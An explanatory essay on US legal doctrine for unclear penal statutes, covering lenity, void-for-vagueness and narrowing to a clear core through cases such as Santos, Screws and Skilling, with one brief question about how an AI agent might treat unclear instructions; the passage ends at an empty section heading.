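# Striking down vague rules and narrowing ambiguous ones: void-for-vagueness, lenity and unclear instructions to AI agents

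## How the law treats a rule whose meaning is unclear

Courts in the United States have two main remedies for a criminal statute whose meaning is unclear. Under the rule of lenity, a court that still finds more than one plausible reading after trying to resolve the ambiguity adopts the one that favours the accused. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court holds that the statute is too indefinite to enforce, and the legislature must write a new one if it wants a law on the subject. Judges more often narrow a statute than void it, keeping the clear part and dropping the rest. The Supreme Court did this in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) when it limited one federal fraud law to bribes and kickbacks.

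All of this concerns penal rules, which attach punishment or a similar penalty to conduct. Most are criminal statutes, but Johnson (2024), in *Vagueness Avoidance* (*Virginia Law Review*), also counts civil statutes that penalize violators. Early American courts took much the same view of forfeitures and fines that a modern lawyer might classify as civil.

Legislatures write these rules. Only Congress can create federal crimes. The Supreme Court held in 1812 that a federal court cannot try anyone for an act until Congress has made it a crime and fixed a punishment for it. More than a dozen states still allow judges to create crimes, although judges there mostly convict people of the same few offences that no statute lists.

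According to Open Casebook's *Legality, Vagueness and Interpretation*, ordinary people have to interpret a statute to work out whether they may do something, police officers and prosecutors interpret it when they decide whom to arrest and charge, and the courts have the final say. A person can therefore be arrested and charged under an unclear statute before a judge considers its wording.

The law's treatment of unclear rules rests on the principle of legality, usually given in Latin as *nullum crimen sine lege* (no crime without law). It requires the state to define a crime before punishing anyone for it. A legislature that enacts an unclear statute has formally complied, because it published some words in advance. But if those words do not settle which conduct is criminal, someone will have to settle it later, when a defendant is already on trial. According to Johnson, it is no secret that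 legislatures often enact very broad and indefinite penal statutes, which give prosecutors and police enormous discretion over whom to pursue.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and contestability

A rule is indeterminate when its words do not settle the case at hand, even with all the ordinary aids to interpretation. Philosophers of language distinguish vague rules from ambiguous ones, though people use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech, and the difference affects what a court can do about an indeterminate rule.

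A word is ambiguous when it has a few distinct possible meanings. Johnson borrows an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, a sentence about a man with a happy smile and blue eyes. "Blue" could describe the colour of the man's eyes or the sadness in them. Another line or two of context usually makes the meaning clear.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no fact about the language settles. "Tall" is the standard example. Among adult men, the basketball player Stephen Curry is tall at 6'2" and the actor Tom Cruise, at 5'7", is not. Whether a man of 5'10" is tall has no answer, and measuring him again would not settle it. Context helps less here than it does with "blue", because it moves the borderline cases without removing them. If the speaker is comparing professional basketball players, Curry is no longer tall, Victor Wembanyama (7'4") clearly is, and Jayson Tatum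 (6'8") is now a borderline case.

A word can also be contestable, meaning that it invokes a value standard whose content people dispute. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits "unreasonable" searches, and two people who know every fact about a search may still disagree about whether it was unreasonable, because they disagree about how much justification the police should need. Johnson adds that a word can call for a value judgment without being indeterminate. If everyone in the community made the same judgment, "unreasonable" would be a usable instruction.

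A word can be unclear in several of these ways at once. Even after a reader resolves the ambiguity in "blue" and knows it refers to colour, the word is still vague, because some shades of turquoise could pass for either blue or green.

The usual picture of a vague rule comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), in which the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are harder to classify. Hart called the plain cases the core of the word's settled meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. He argued that judges cannot decide the debatable cases by logic alone. A judge can use logic to work out what follows if a toy car counts as a vehicle, but not to determine whether it counts as one. Hart concluded that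 someone has to take responsibility for deciding, and that a sensible decision will draw on some idea of what the law ought to be.

Unclear criminal statutes raise a problem that unclear park notices do not, because a judge who must consult an idea of what the law ought to be in order to convict has helped to write the crime. Hart noticed that criminal law might call for a special policy. He suggested that some decisions that look mechanical come from a conviction that it is fairer to give a criminal statute the meaning that would occur to an ordinary person, even at some cost to other values. He thought this was itself a social policy, and "possibly a bad one".

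The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected to this picture almost at once, in an exchange that Schauer (2008) retells in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes a rule's core, and asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to say that the rule obviously excludes the memorial. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. This is a good objection to the idea that a dictionary can find a rule's core, but a weaker objection to the idea that the core exists. Somebody who drives an ordinary car across the grass for fun is a clear case on both Hart's view and Fuller's, whether the word alone makes it clear or the word together with the rule's evident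 purpose.

Two further problems complicate enforcing only the core of a rule. The first is that the edge of the core may be blurred. A yellow banana is ripe and a green one is not, but some shades in between are unclear, and it is also hard to say exactly where those shades begin. Johnson therefore speaks of a "practically identifiable core", one that a court can pick out with reasonable accuracy even though it has no exact boundary. The second problem is that some words have no scale on which to place a core. "Game", Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, covers ball games, board games and mind games, which overlap in many ways but have no one feature in common. Identifying the core of such a word is much less certain than identifying which men are definitely tall.

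Legal theorists distinguish two jobs that a court may have to do, interpretation and construction. Interpretation means finding out what the words mean, from evidence such as grammar, dictionaries and the surrounding provisions. Construction means giving the words legal effect, which includes supplying a rule that the words do not contain where their meaning runs out. Interpretation resolves most ambiguity but not vagueness or contestability, since even a perfectly accurate definition of "tall" would not give the word a sharp boundary. Judges tend to call both jobs "interpretation", mostly without harm, because in an easy case the step from meaning to effect is too short to notice.

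### Lenity and the void-for-vagueness doctrine

In its modern form, lenity is a tie-breaker that favors the defendant when an ambiguous criminal statute has two plausible interpretations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025). Shadgett (2022) describes the modern practice as a rigid sequence in which the court first decides whether the statute is ambiguous and selects the narrower reading only if it is. The rule is far older than this procedure, and scholars have traced it to thirteenth-century England. Its best-known American statement comes from *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), which Harawa recounts in *Reviving lenity*. Prosecutors had charged Wiltberger with manslaughter for a killing aboard an American ship on the Tigris River in China, under a statute about killings on the "high seas". The government argued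 that Congress could hardly have meant to let such crimes go unpunished because they happened on a river. Chief Justice John Marshall acknowledged the force of this argument but rejected it, because a river is not the high seas and Congress could pass a law about killings on rivers if it wanted to punish them.

Marshall bases lenity on the separation of powers. The legislature defines crimes, so a court that stretches a statute to cover a bad act has taken over the legislature's job. Johnson (2025), in *Major-Questions Lenity*, also finds that the historic rule is rooted in the separation of powers. Harawa adds fair notice as a second ground. The current Supreme Court justices disagree about how much doubt a court must have before lenity applies.

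Under the constitutional doctrine of void for vagueness, a penal statute is void if ordinary people could not tell from it what conduct it punishes, or if it sets so few standards that officials can enforce it more or less as they please. For federal statutes, the doctrine rests on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. In recent years the Supreme Court has used it to strike down three related federal provisions on violent or dangerous felonies, in *Johnson v. United States*, *Sessions v. Dimaya* and *United States v. Davis*. Despite the doctrine's name, courts apply it to any sufficiently indefinite wording, whether the wording is vague in the philosophers' sense (as "tall" is), contestable, or both.

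Judges and scholars give three grounds for the doctrine. One is fair notice. Criminal law presupposes that people can choose whether to obey, and they cannot make that choice if they have no way of finding out what the law forbids. Another is the risk of arbitrary enforcement. An unclear statute lets police officers decide who looks like an offender, rather than helping them recognise forbidden conduct, and this leaves obvious room for prejudice.

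The remaining ground is the one Marshall relied on in *Wiltberger*, that legislatures define crimes, not courts or police. Justice Neil Gorsuch began the majority opinion in *Davis*, a 5–4 decision from 2019 about a law on the use of firearms in certain violent crimes, with this principle. "In our constitutional order, a vague law is no law at all," he wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘A vague law is no law at all’*. On this view, only elected representatives can write new federal crimes, and when they pass a law whose meaning can't be determined, they in effect tell someone else to write the crime.

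Johnson thinks this last ground explains what federal courts are mainly doing when they review federal statutes. That view has some merit, because "fair notice" and "arbitrary enforcement" are themselves vague and contestable phrases. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in 1948 that indefiniteness is an indefinite concept. Whether the legislature supplied any standard of conduct, or left the police and the courts to invent one, is at least a more definite question. But if Hart was right, somebody has to decide the cases at the edge of every general word, so every criminal statute delegates a little. The doctrine can only condemn delegation past some point, and no formula fixes that point. In practice, as Open Casebook observes, a statute can be quite vague by any ordinary standard and still survive.

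### Four responses to one unclear word

Johnson imagines a legislature that increases the punishment for certain violent crimes when the victim is "a child" but does not define the word.

"Child" is ambiguous because it can mean someone's offspring of any age or any young person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same word to show how often ambiguity and vagueness occur together. The rest of the statute may well settle which sense applies. If the surrounding provisions deal with people who attack their prospective heirs, "child" very likely means the attacker's own offspring, and a man who assaults his thirty-year-old son faces the higher penalty. If they deal with schools and playgrounds, "child" means a young person, and the higher penalty doesn't apply to that assault.

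Even if the court decides that "child" means "young person", the word is still vague. Johnson suggests that a court might sensibly regard anyone aged twelve or under as clearly a child, anyone eighteen or over as clearly not one, and anyone in between as a borderline case. Further study of English will not show whether a victim of fifteen is a child. Each of the grounds for the vagueness doctrine applies here, though weakly. The attacker could not have known which penalty applied, one prosecutor may seek the higher sentence where another would not, and the legislature never decided the question.

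A court with this statute in front of it can do one of four things:

1. It can adopt the best reading, meaning the one that the text, context and purpose most strongly support. The statute stays in force in that sense, to its full extent.
2. It can adopt the reading that favours the accused. The statute stays in force in that sense, and the competing sense drops out.
3. It can enforce only the core. The higher penalty survives for victims of twelve and under, and the court cuts away the doubtful years above that.
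4. It can enforce nothing. The higher penalty disappears for every victim, and only the ordinary law of assault remains.

The table illustrates the differences with particular victims. The first row assumes that context points to heirs. The second assumes that context gives no guidance and that the defendant attacked his adult son, so "young person" is the reading that helps him. The third assumes that the court has already settled on "young person".

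| What the court does | Attacker's own son, aged 30 | Stranger aged 9 | Stranger aged 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the best reading (here, "offspring") | Higher penalty | Ordinary penalty | Ordinary penalty |
| Adopts the reading that favours the accused (here, "young person") | Ordinary penalty | Higher penalty | Still doubtful |
| Enforces only the core of "young person" | Ordinary penalty | Higher penalty | Ordinary penalty |
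| Enforces nothing | Ordinary penalty | Ordinary penalty | Ordinary penalty |

Choosing the reading that favours the accused removes the ambiguity but leaves the vagueness, so the next court must still decide whether a fifteen-year-old is a "child". Which reading is lenient also depends on the case, because neither sense of "child" includes the other. If the first defendant had attacked a nine-year-old stranger, "offspring" would have been the lenient reading. Age limits don't raise this problem, because a rule for victims of fifteen and under covers everyone protected by a rule for victims of twelve and under. A court that wants the narrower rule can therefore identify it.

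A person who attacked a fifteen-year-old escapes the higher penalty whether the court enforces only the statute's clear core or voids the statute entirely. The choice matters for a person who attacked a nine-year-old. That defendant has no real complaint about notice, since nobody doubts that a nine-year-old is a child, but would escape the higher penalty if the court voided the statute. Courts are understandably reluctant to allow this when the statute has a clear core. They can also postpone deciding where the statute's outer limit lies. If the victim is nine, the court need only hold that the statute covers nine-year-olds, and can leave fifteen-year-olds for a later case.

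Enforcing the core also has a drawback, because the court chose the number twelve. The legislature wrote only "child", and another court might sensibly have chosen eleven or thirteen. Johnson concedes that drawing the line takes a normative judgment, but argues that the court stays faithful to the legislature because everything it keeps lies within what the legislature's word plainly covered. A court that voids the statute doesn't choose a number. The *Davis* majority, quoted in Reason, said the court's role is "to treat the law as a nullity and invite Congress to try again".

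An AI agent's principal, the person or body whose instructions it follows, can also give it an instruction that leaves unclear what it should do. When the instruction is radically unclear, should the agent follow the narrowest reading, or decline to act and tell the principal why?

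## When lenity can settle the matter and when it cannot

The word "proceeds" can mean all the money a business takes in, or only what remains after costs. In *United States v. Santos* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court had to choose between these meanings, and four of the five justices in the majority used lenity to do it.

From the 1970s until 1994, Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery in Indiana. His runners gathered bets in bars and restaurants, kept a commission of 15 to 25 per cent, and passed the rest to collectors, who brought it to Santos. He paid the winners and the collectors out of this money. A federal statute forbids using the "proceeds" of certain crimes to carry them on, and prosecutors argued that Santos violated it by making these payments. He received five years in prison for gambling and seventeen and a half for money laundering.

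Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four, began with the ordinary aids to interpretation. Dictionaries gave both meanings. In a few other criminal provisions, Congress had defined "proceeds" sometimes as receipts and sometimes as profits. Scalia tried both meanings everywhere the word appeared in the money-laundering statute, and each made sense every time. "The tie must go to the defendant," he concluded. Santos had paid his winners and staff out of receipts, and nobody had tried to prove that the money was profit, so the laundering convictions could not stand.

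The government objected that this reading would defeat the statute's purpose, which it took to be punishing criminals who hide or reinvest their takings. Scalia answered that the purpose depends on what "proceeds" means. If it means profits, Congress was worried about criminals using the gains from one crime to finance the next. The government also pointed out that profits are harder to prove than receipts, and Scalia replied that courts resolve doubts in favour of defendants. He also objected that the government's reading would make nearly every illegal lottery a money-laundering operation, because nearly every lottery pays its winners. A crime for which Congress had set a maximum of five years would then carry up to twenty more.

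Lenity worked in this case because the court could list the readings, and one covered less conduct than the other. Suppose a lottery takes in $1,000, pays $600 to winners and $200 to collectors, and spends the remaining $200 on a new betting room. All three payments count if "proceeds" means receipts, but only the last counts if it means profits. Because profits are part of receipts, anyone punishable under the "profits" reading is also punishable under the "receipts" reading. The "profits" reading is therefore better for defendants in general, not just for Santos.

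Many disputes about what a defendant must have known have the same structure. Solan (1998), in *Law, Language, and Lenity*, discusses *Liparota v. United States* (1985), in which the owner of a lunch counter had bought food stamps for less than their face value. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired food stamps in a way that broke the regulations, but it was unclear whether the buyer had to know only that he was acquiring food stamps or also that the purchase was unlawful. The Court chose the second reading, which helps every defendant because requiring the prosecution to prove more can only narrow the crime.

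If a court guesses wrong about what an ambiguous statute means, the legislature can amend the statute. In 2009, for example, Congress amended the money-laundering statute so that "proceeds" includes gross receipts.

Clear examples of lenity settling a case are fairly rare, however. Even the result in *Santos* depended on a fifth vote from Justice John Paul Stevens, who thought that "proceeds" could mean profits for a lottery and gross revenue for a drug business. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Overcriminalization and the rule of lenity* notes disagreement about whether a statute must be "grievously ambiguous" or just ambiguous before lenity applies. Johnson found no case in a recent ten-year period in which the Supreme Court firmly relied on lenity to narrow a penal statute.

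### Vague words

Johnson, following Solan's later work, distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have a discrete number of possible meanings, from vague terms, which have practically innumerable ones. If a statute forbids driving at a "dangerous" speed, a court could draw the line at 58 miles an hour, or 59, or 63, and no dictionary will narrow the choice to two.

Telling a court to choose the narrowest meaning doesn't help, because there is usually a narrower one. "Tall" could mean over 6'4", or over 6'6", and a court that kept choosing the stricter standard would end up with a rule that covered nobody. In *Wiltberger*, the case about the killing on the Tigris River, Chief Justice Marshall warned courts not to read penal laws so strictly that they exclude cases the words ordinarily cover. This is sensible advice, but a court that follows it needs something other than lenity to decide where to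 stop.

Johnson concludes that vagueness does not trigger lenity in its modern form, because the modern rule responds only to grievous ambiguity. If a court has decided that "child" means a young person and must now decide whether a fifteen-year-old victim is one, Johnson says lenity is unavailable, even though it looks like the obvious tool. But lenity descends from a broader practice called strict construction, which older English courts sometimes applied to vague terms.

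The Supreme Court's decisions give this view some support. Solan reviewed the Court's criminal cases up to 1998 and found it much more willing to apply lenity to ambiguous statutes than to vague ones. When the question was how broadly a concept applied, the government usually won. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), for example, the Court held that a man who tried to trade a gun for cocaine had "used" a firearm.

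But in 1992 the Supreme Court applied lenity by name and ruled for a gunmaker, Thompson/Center Arms. The company sold a kit containing a pistol, a shoulder stock and a barrel extension. A customer could attach all the parts to make a long-barrelled rifle, or leave off the extension to make a short-barrelled one. The company owed a special tax only if it had made a short-barrelled rifle, and the Court could not tell whether the legal definition of "making" one covered selling the kit. The company was suing only for a tax refund, but the same definition also applied in criminal cases.

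Nam, in *Lenity and the Meaning of Statutes*, objects to this ruling because it used lenity in a tax dispute, where nobody faced punishment. But Nam thinks lenity ordinarily applies to vague criminal statutes. In Nam's view, a court applying it keeps the clear cases and drops the borderline ones, so a rule against vehicles in a park covers cars but not wheelbarrows. Nam also cites *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Court held that a stolen aeroplane was not a "motor vehicle". The opinion never mentions lenity, though later courts have cited it as a lenity case.

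Johnson's claim is therefore too strong as a description of everything courts do. A court can restate any borderline case as a choice between two readings, one that includes the defendant's act and one that leaves it out. The government's reading of "making" covered everything that the company's reading covered, plus the kit. Framed this way, the dispute looks like *Santos*, and lenity can settle it. But lenity doesn't settle where "making" begins, so if another company sells a kit with one part missing, a court will have to decide again. Solan similarly argues that Congress can correct a mistaken choice between two meanings but can't correct vagueness in the same way, because new borderline cases keep turning up.

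Keeping only the clear cases creates a further difficulty, because the boundary of the clear cases is also vague. Nam illustrates this with a statute against driving at a dangerous speed. Suppose that on a particular street, on a particular morning, these facts hold:

| Description | Speeds it covers | Speeds a reader pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 mph and above | 70 mph and above |
| Clearly dangerous | 70 mph and above | 80 mph and above |
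| Clearly clearly dangerous | 80 mph and above | 90 mph and above |

Nam assumes that people reading a rule think only of its clear cases. Joe reads a statute against "dangerous" driving, thinks of speeds of 70 and above, and drives at 60. It would be unfair to punish him, so the court applies lenity and holds that the statute forbids only clearly dangerous driving. Steve then reads the court's opinion, thinks of the clear cases of *clearly* dangerous driving, which start at 80, and drives at 70. By the same argument, it would be unfair to punish Steve, and then somebody driving at 80. Nam calls the result absurd because courts would have to let many dangerous drivers go free.

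If a court tried to stop this by setting the limit at 70, that number might suit one street on a Wednesday morning but not another on a Saturday night, because the statute in the example makes danger depend on the width of the road, the traffic and other conditions. For "vehicle", there is no number a court could set.

The weak point in this argument is Steve, who is careful enough to look up a judicial opinion yet pictures only the most extreme cases of what it forbids. Somebody that careful would more likely see that 70 is risky and slow down. A more modest version of the argument survives, because a court that replaces "dangerous" with "clearly dangerous" moves the doubtful cases to a higher speed without getting rid of them. There will always be somebody near the new threshold with a complaint, though the driver doing 100 never has one.

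Nam proposes that courts stop using lenity to decide what statutes mean. Lenity would instead be an excuse, like duress, for a defendant whose act the statute did not clearly forbid. Courts would then not have to redefine "dangerous" after each trial. But they would still have to decide whether driving at 70 was clearly dangerous, so the excuse would have borderline cases too.

### Readings that do not nest

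Lenity can also fail to resolve an ambiguity, even when the court has only two readings to compare. Suppose we number the acts that a statute might punish. If reading A covers acts {1, 2} and reading B covers {1, 2, 3}, then A is narrower because B covers everything A covers and more, just as "receipts" includes "profits". If A covers {1, 2} and B covers {3, 4}, neither reading is narrower, and no act is a crime under both. If A covers {1, 2} and B covers {2, 3}, neither is narrower, but act 2 is a crime under both.

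Nam gives an example of the last kind. An imaginary Bank Safety Act makes it a crime to start a fire within a hundred feet of a "bank", and nothing in the Act shows whether this means a financial institution or the side of a river. Defendant A lit a fire beside a financial institution, and Defendant B lit one beside a river. Each can fairly say that the Act gave no clear warning. Lenity requires the court to favour the defendant, but either reading of "bank" frees one defendant and convicts the other.

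Trying A and B separately doesn't solve the problem. If each court picks the reading that helps the defendant in front of it, "bank" will mean "riverbank" in A's trial and "financial bank" in B's. Scalia rejected this approach in *Santos*, where he answered Stevens's suggestion about lotteries and drug businesses by writing that judges cannot give the same words in the same provision different meanings in different cases. But if the first decision binds later courts, the outcome depends on who is tried first. If A is, the word will mean "riverbank" from then on, and B will go to prison while A goes free, even though both had the same warning.

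The court could instead hold that the Act punishes nothing. Nam objects by adding Defendant C, who lit a fire beside a financial bank on a riverbank. C broke the law on either reading and has no excuse, but would go free with the others.

Nam's proposed excuse would convict C and acquit A and B, which is the fairest result. In effect, the court would enforce only the overlap between the readings. This is no longer lenity in its usual form, because the court isn't choosing either reading, and "bank" can't mean "financial bank on a river". The approach also works only if the readings overlap. A garbled health rule, for example, might be read as either requiring customers to wear masks in pharmacies or forbidding them to. Every customer would break the rule on exactly one reading, so punishing only what both readings forbid would mean punishing nobody.

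| Acts under reading A | Acts under reading B | Narrowest reading | Acts covered by both | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | A | 1, 2 | "Proceeds" as profits or receipts |
| 1, 2 | 2, 3 | None | 2 | "Bank" as a financial or a river bank |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | None | None | A rule that requires masks or forbids them |

Nam concedes that such cases may be rare, since context usually shows which kind of bank a legislature meant. But the two senses of "child" overlap in the same way.

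Punishments can also be hard to rank. Solan describes *United States v. Granderson* (1994), in which a statute set the minimum penalty for revoked probation at one-third of the "original sentence". The justices found three possible readings, which led to twenty months in prison, two months in prison, or twenty months of further probation, perhaps with part of a fine. The majority applied lenity and chose two months in prison. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that a court serious about lenity would have chosen the most lenient option, which he took to be probation. Most defendants would probably agree with him, but a longer term of probation and a shorter term in prison can't be ranked by length alone, as two prison terms can.

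### Whether lenity and the vagueness doctrine differ in degree or in kind

Scholars disagree about how lenity relates to the void-for-vagueness doctrine. The criminal law scholar Herbert Packer called lenity the "junior version of the vagueness doctrine". This suggests that the two differ in degree, with courts reading a somewhat unclear statute in the defendant's favour and striking down a very unclear one.

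In a 1985 article on legality and vagueness, John Jeffries also played down the importance of lenity as a separate rule. He argued that it does not serve its stated purposes of giving fair notice and leaving the legislature to define crimes. According to Solan, Jeffries wanted to replace it with a general principle that courts should interpret statutes to maximise the rule of law. A judge who followed that principle could ask the same question about every unclear statute, whatever made it unclear. Solan answers that borderline cases will recur whether or not courts keep lenity, and that judges will still need a way to decide them when they have no other guidance.

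Johnson thinks ambiguity and vagueness differ in kind, because a court can resolve an ambiguity by choosing among the meanings the language supplies, but has to draw the line itself when a term is vague.

*Santos* counts against the idea that only the amount of doubt matters. Scalia found no reason to prefer one meaning of "proceeds" to the other, which is as much doubt as two readings can produce, and the choice affected a great many crimes. If more doubt always brought a statute closer to being void, this one should have been in serious danger, but lenity handles a perfect tie between two nested readings better than any other case.

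The kit in Thompson/Center is harder for Johnson to explain, since "making" was vague at the edges and the Court used lenity anyway. Packer's description fits the case better, because the reasons for favoring the defendant don't depend on whether the wording is vague or ambiguous. Someone who can't tell whether a kit counts has the same complaint about notice as someone who can't tell what "proceeds" means.

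Lenity can't settle the meaning of the Bank Safety Act because neither reading of "bank" falls entirely within the other, so a court has no narrower reading to choose. Neither view explains this failure. A simple division between ambiguity and vagueness predicts that lenity will work, since the Act is ambiguous, with only two possible meanings. The amount of doubt doesn't explain the failure either, since a judge could be just as unsure about "proceeds", which lenity can settle.

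Johnson is more accurate about what a court can do, and Packer about why it should want to help the defendant. But Johnson's distinction must also require that one reading cover only conduct that every other reading also covers. When a word is vague, a court can meet that condition in a single dispute by asking only whether the word covers the defendant's act.

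## Narrowing a vague rule to its clear core

When lenity can't settle what a statute covers, a court can still avoid voiding it by enforcing it only against the conduct its words plainly reach. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court said that judges have a duty to do this if a reasonable construction can make the statute definite, and that a few doubtful cases at the edges don't make it void. The duty matters in practice. By Johnson's count, the Court has voided federal statutes for vagueness in only two sets of cases in more than a hundred years.

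Judges narrowed statutes this way for decades without much explanation of why they were allowed to. Johnson's 2024 article offers a justification and calls the practice vagueness avoidance, because the court avoids holding the statute void.

### Keeping the core and cutting the rest

A court following Johnson's method writes a supplementary rule that limits the statute to its identifiable core, such as by reading "child" to mean victims aged twelve and under. People outside the core aren't punished, so the court doesn't convict anyone of a crime it defined after the event, and people inside the core had fair warning.

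Johnson compares the result to severance, the ordinary practice of striking down the unconstitutional part of a statute and leaving the rest in force. Severance usually removes specific words, whereas narrowing "child" leaves the word in the statute and excludes only cases with victims aged thirteen to seventeen. The comparison is useful because it treats narrowing as a partial defeat for the legislature, so the court need not pretend that the legislature never wanted to cover the doubtful cases.

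A court severs the unclear cases only if the defendant's own case is one of them. If the victim was nine, the judge needn't decide whether the statute covers fifteen-year-olds. The defendant may object that nobody can tell, but courts traditionally reject that objection. As the Supreme Court repeated in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), people whose own conduct a law clearly forbids can't complain that it is vague about someone else's. The challengers wanted, among other things, to teach members of a designated terrorist organisation how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court held that most of their plans plainly fell within the law's ban on giving such groups "training" or "expert advice".

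This rule follows from a general restriction on arguing other people's rights. Johnson quotes the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule as saying that if a statute had to stand or fall as a whole, a court would have to examine every possible application before it could apply the statute to anyone. Free speech is an exception, since a defendant can sometimes challenge a law for its effect on other speakers. The rule also presupposes that the statute has a clear core, because a judge who says the defendant's act is clearly forbidden assumes that the statute clearly forbids something.

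Lawyers often treat this narrowing as an application of constitutional avoidance, the practice of preferring a plausible reading under which a statute is valid. Johnson thinks they are mistaken, because constitutional avoidance needs at least two readings to choose between. The older version of it rests on the sensible guess that legislatures don't usually mean to pass void statutes. The newer version tells courts to avoid even readings that merely raise serious constitutional doubts, and critics answer that a legislature may have wanted to go right up to the constitutional limit. Both versions require the court to choose among separate meanings, which a vague word doesn't provide.

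Vagueness avoidance can only narrow a statute, but other kinds of constitutional avoidance can also broaden one. Suppose a pension law could be read to cover only widows or both widows and widowers. If covering only widows would be unlawful discrimination, the court adopts the broader reading to save the law.

Johnson adds that vagueness gives judges less room than ambiguity to reach the result they want. A judge who finds "child" ambiguous can choose between two quite different crimes, while one who finds it vague might draw the line at eleven, twelve or thirteen, and most of the statute survives wherever the line falls. This is a fair point about words that have a scale, but it is harder to make about a phrase like "honest services", as *Skilling* shows.

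### *Screws* and rights already made definite

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Screws v. United States* (1945) arose from the death of Robert Hall, a Black man of about thirty. Late one night Sheriff Screws of Baker County, Georgia, and two other officers arrested Hall on a warrant for stealing a tyre. They handcuffed him, drove him to the courthouse and beat him with their fists and a two-pound blackjack. After knocking him to the ground, they kept beating him for fifteen to thirty minutes, until he lost consciousness. He died in hospital within the hour. There was evidence that Screws had a grudge against Hall and had threatened to "get" him.

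Homicide was a crime under Georgia law, not federal law, so federal prosecutors used a civil rights statute dating back to 1866. It set a penalty of up to a year in prison for anyone who, under colour of law, "willfully" deprived a person of rights protected by the Constitution. The prosecutors relied on the right to due process, since the officers had killed Hall without a trial.

The officers argued that nobody could tell what this statute prohibited. The Court had described due process in very general terms, such as principles "ranked as fundamental", and kept changing its mind about the details. Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote for four justices, took the argument seriously. Under the usual rule of criminal intent, a person has to intend the act but doesn't have to know it is illegal. A school official who made pupils salute the flag might therefore become a federal criminal when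 the Court later held the requirement unconstitutional. Douglas compared such a statute to the laws that the emperor Caligula published in tiny handwriting in a corner where nobody could copy them.

Douglas solved the problem by relying on the word "willfully", which Congress had added in 1909 to make the statute "less severe". He read it to require a purpose of depriving someone of a specific federal right that the Constitution, a statute or a court decision had already made definite. Under this reading, an officer commits the crime if he keeps enforcing a type of ordinance after the Court has held it invalid, but not if he violates a right that no court has yet recognised.

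Douglas also considered keeping the usual rule of intent and limiting the statute to rights that the Constitution itself spells out. That would have removed due process from the statute altogether, and he preferred a reading that kept some protection for every kind of right.

Three dissenters, Justices Owen Roberts, Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson, replied that a statute "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps". They argued that "willfully" describes a state of mind, so requiring willfulness doesn't clarify a law if Congress hasn't defined the forbidden act. They imagined a statute that punished anyone who willfully committed whatever the Supreme Court later found to be a deprivation of rights, and asked how Douglas's version differed.

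This objection would be decisive if the statute's validity rested only on the requirement of bad purpose. But Douglas wrote that "willful conduct cannot make definite that which is undefined". On Johnson's reading too, the statute survived because the Court limited it to clearly established rights. Douglas required the right to be definite before the defendant acted, which the dissenters' imaginary statute did not. The dissenters had a better argument when they asked which rights counted as definite, given how often the Court's decisions shifted. Douglas never listed them, but he needed only to be able to say whether an earlier decision had settled the point in a given case, and in some cases that is easy.

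Justice Frank Murphy, who also dissented, thought Hall's case was one of the easy ones, because officers don't need a law library to know that they may not murder a prisoner. In his view, a statute could be vague about some acts and definite about others, and the Court didn't have to sort all of them in the first case. This is essentially the rule about core conduct, and on Johnson's theory Murphy seems to have been right. The Court didn't need to redraw the statute to uphold these convictions.

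The Court instead overturned the convictions. The trial judge had told the jury that the officers were guilty if they used unnecessary force, and hadn't mentioned a purpose to deprive Hall of a constitutional right. The narrower crime required the jury to find that purpose, so the officers were entitled to a new trial. Justice Wiley Rutledge cast the fifth vote for this outcome even though he agreed with Murphy. Narrowing a statute can thus undo the conviction of someone who is very probably guilty of the narrower crime too.

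### *Skilling* and the right of honest services

The federal mail fraud statute forbids using the mail in a scheme "to defraud". For decades lower courts applied it even to people who had cheated nobody out of money. They reasoned that an official who takes a bribe to award a contract deprives the public of his honest service, even if the price is fair and the public loses no money. In *McNally v. United States* (1987) the Supreme Court rejected this theory and limited the statute to schemes to take property. Congress responded by defining fraud to include a scheme "to deprive another of the intangible right of honest services", but it didn't say what that right was.

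Prosecutors used the new law against Jeffrey Skilling, an executive of the energy company Enron. They said he had enriched himself by misrepresenting the company's financial performance, but they did not accuse him of taking bribes.

The Court heard his case alongside two others, and each defendant suggested a different limit on the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deprivation of Honest Services as a Basis for Federal Mail and Wire Fraud Convictions*, one proposed requiring the government to prove a violation of state law, another foreseeable harm, and Skilling private gain.

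Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six justices, adopted none of these. She began with the word "the" in "the intangible right", which suggested that Congress meant a particular right, the one lower courts had recognised before *McNally*. Those courts had consistently applied the fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks, but she found "considerable disarray" outside that core, in a passage reprinted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Skilling v. United States*. She reasoned that Congress had certainly meant to cover at least bribes and kickbacks, and that a wider reading would raise the concerns behind the vagueness doctrine. The Court therefore held that the law covered only bribes and kickbacks. Skilling had taken neither, so he had not committed honest-services fraud.

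The government had also asked the Court to keep undisclosed self-dealing, such as when an official secretly steers business to a company that the official owns. The Court refused, removing what the Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing* calls a significant category of earlier prosecutions. SCOTUSblog reported that the majority warned Congress to take "particular care" if it tried to restore this category, because such a law would leave many questions unanswered. Members of Congress have since proposed bills to restore it.

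### Scalia's objections

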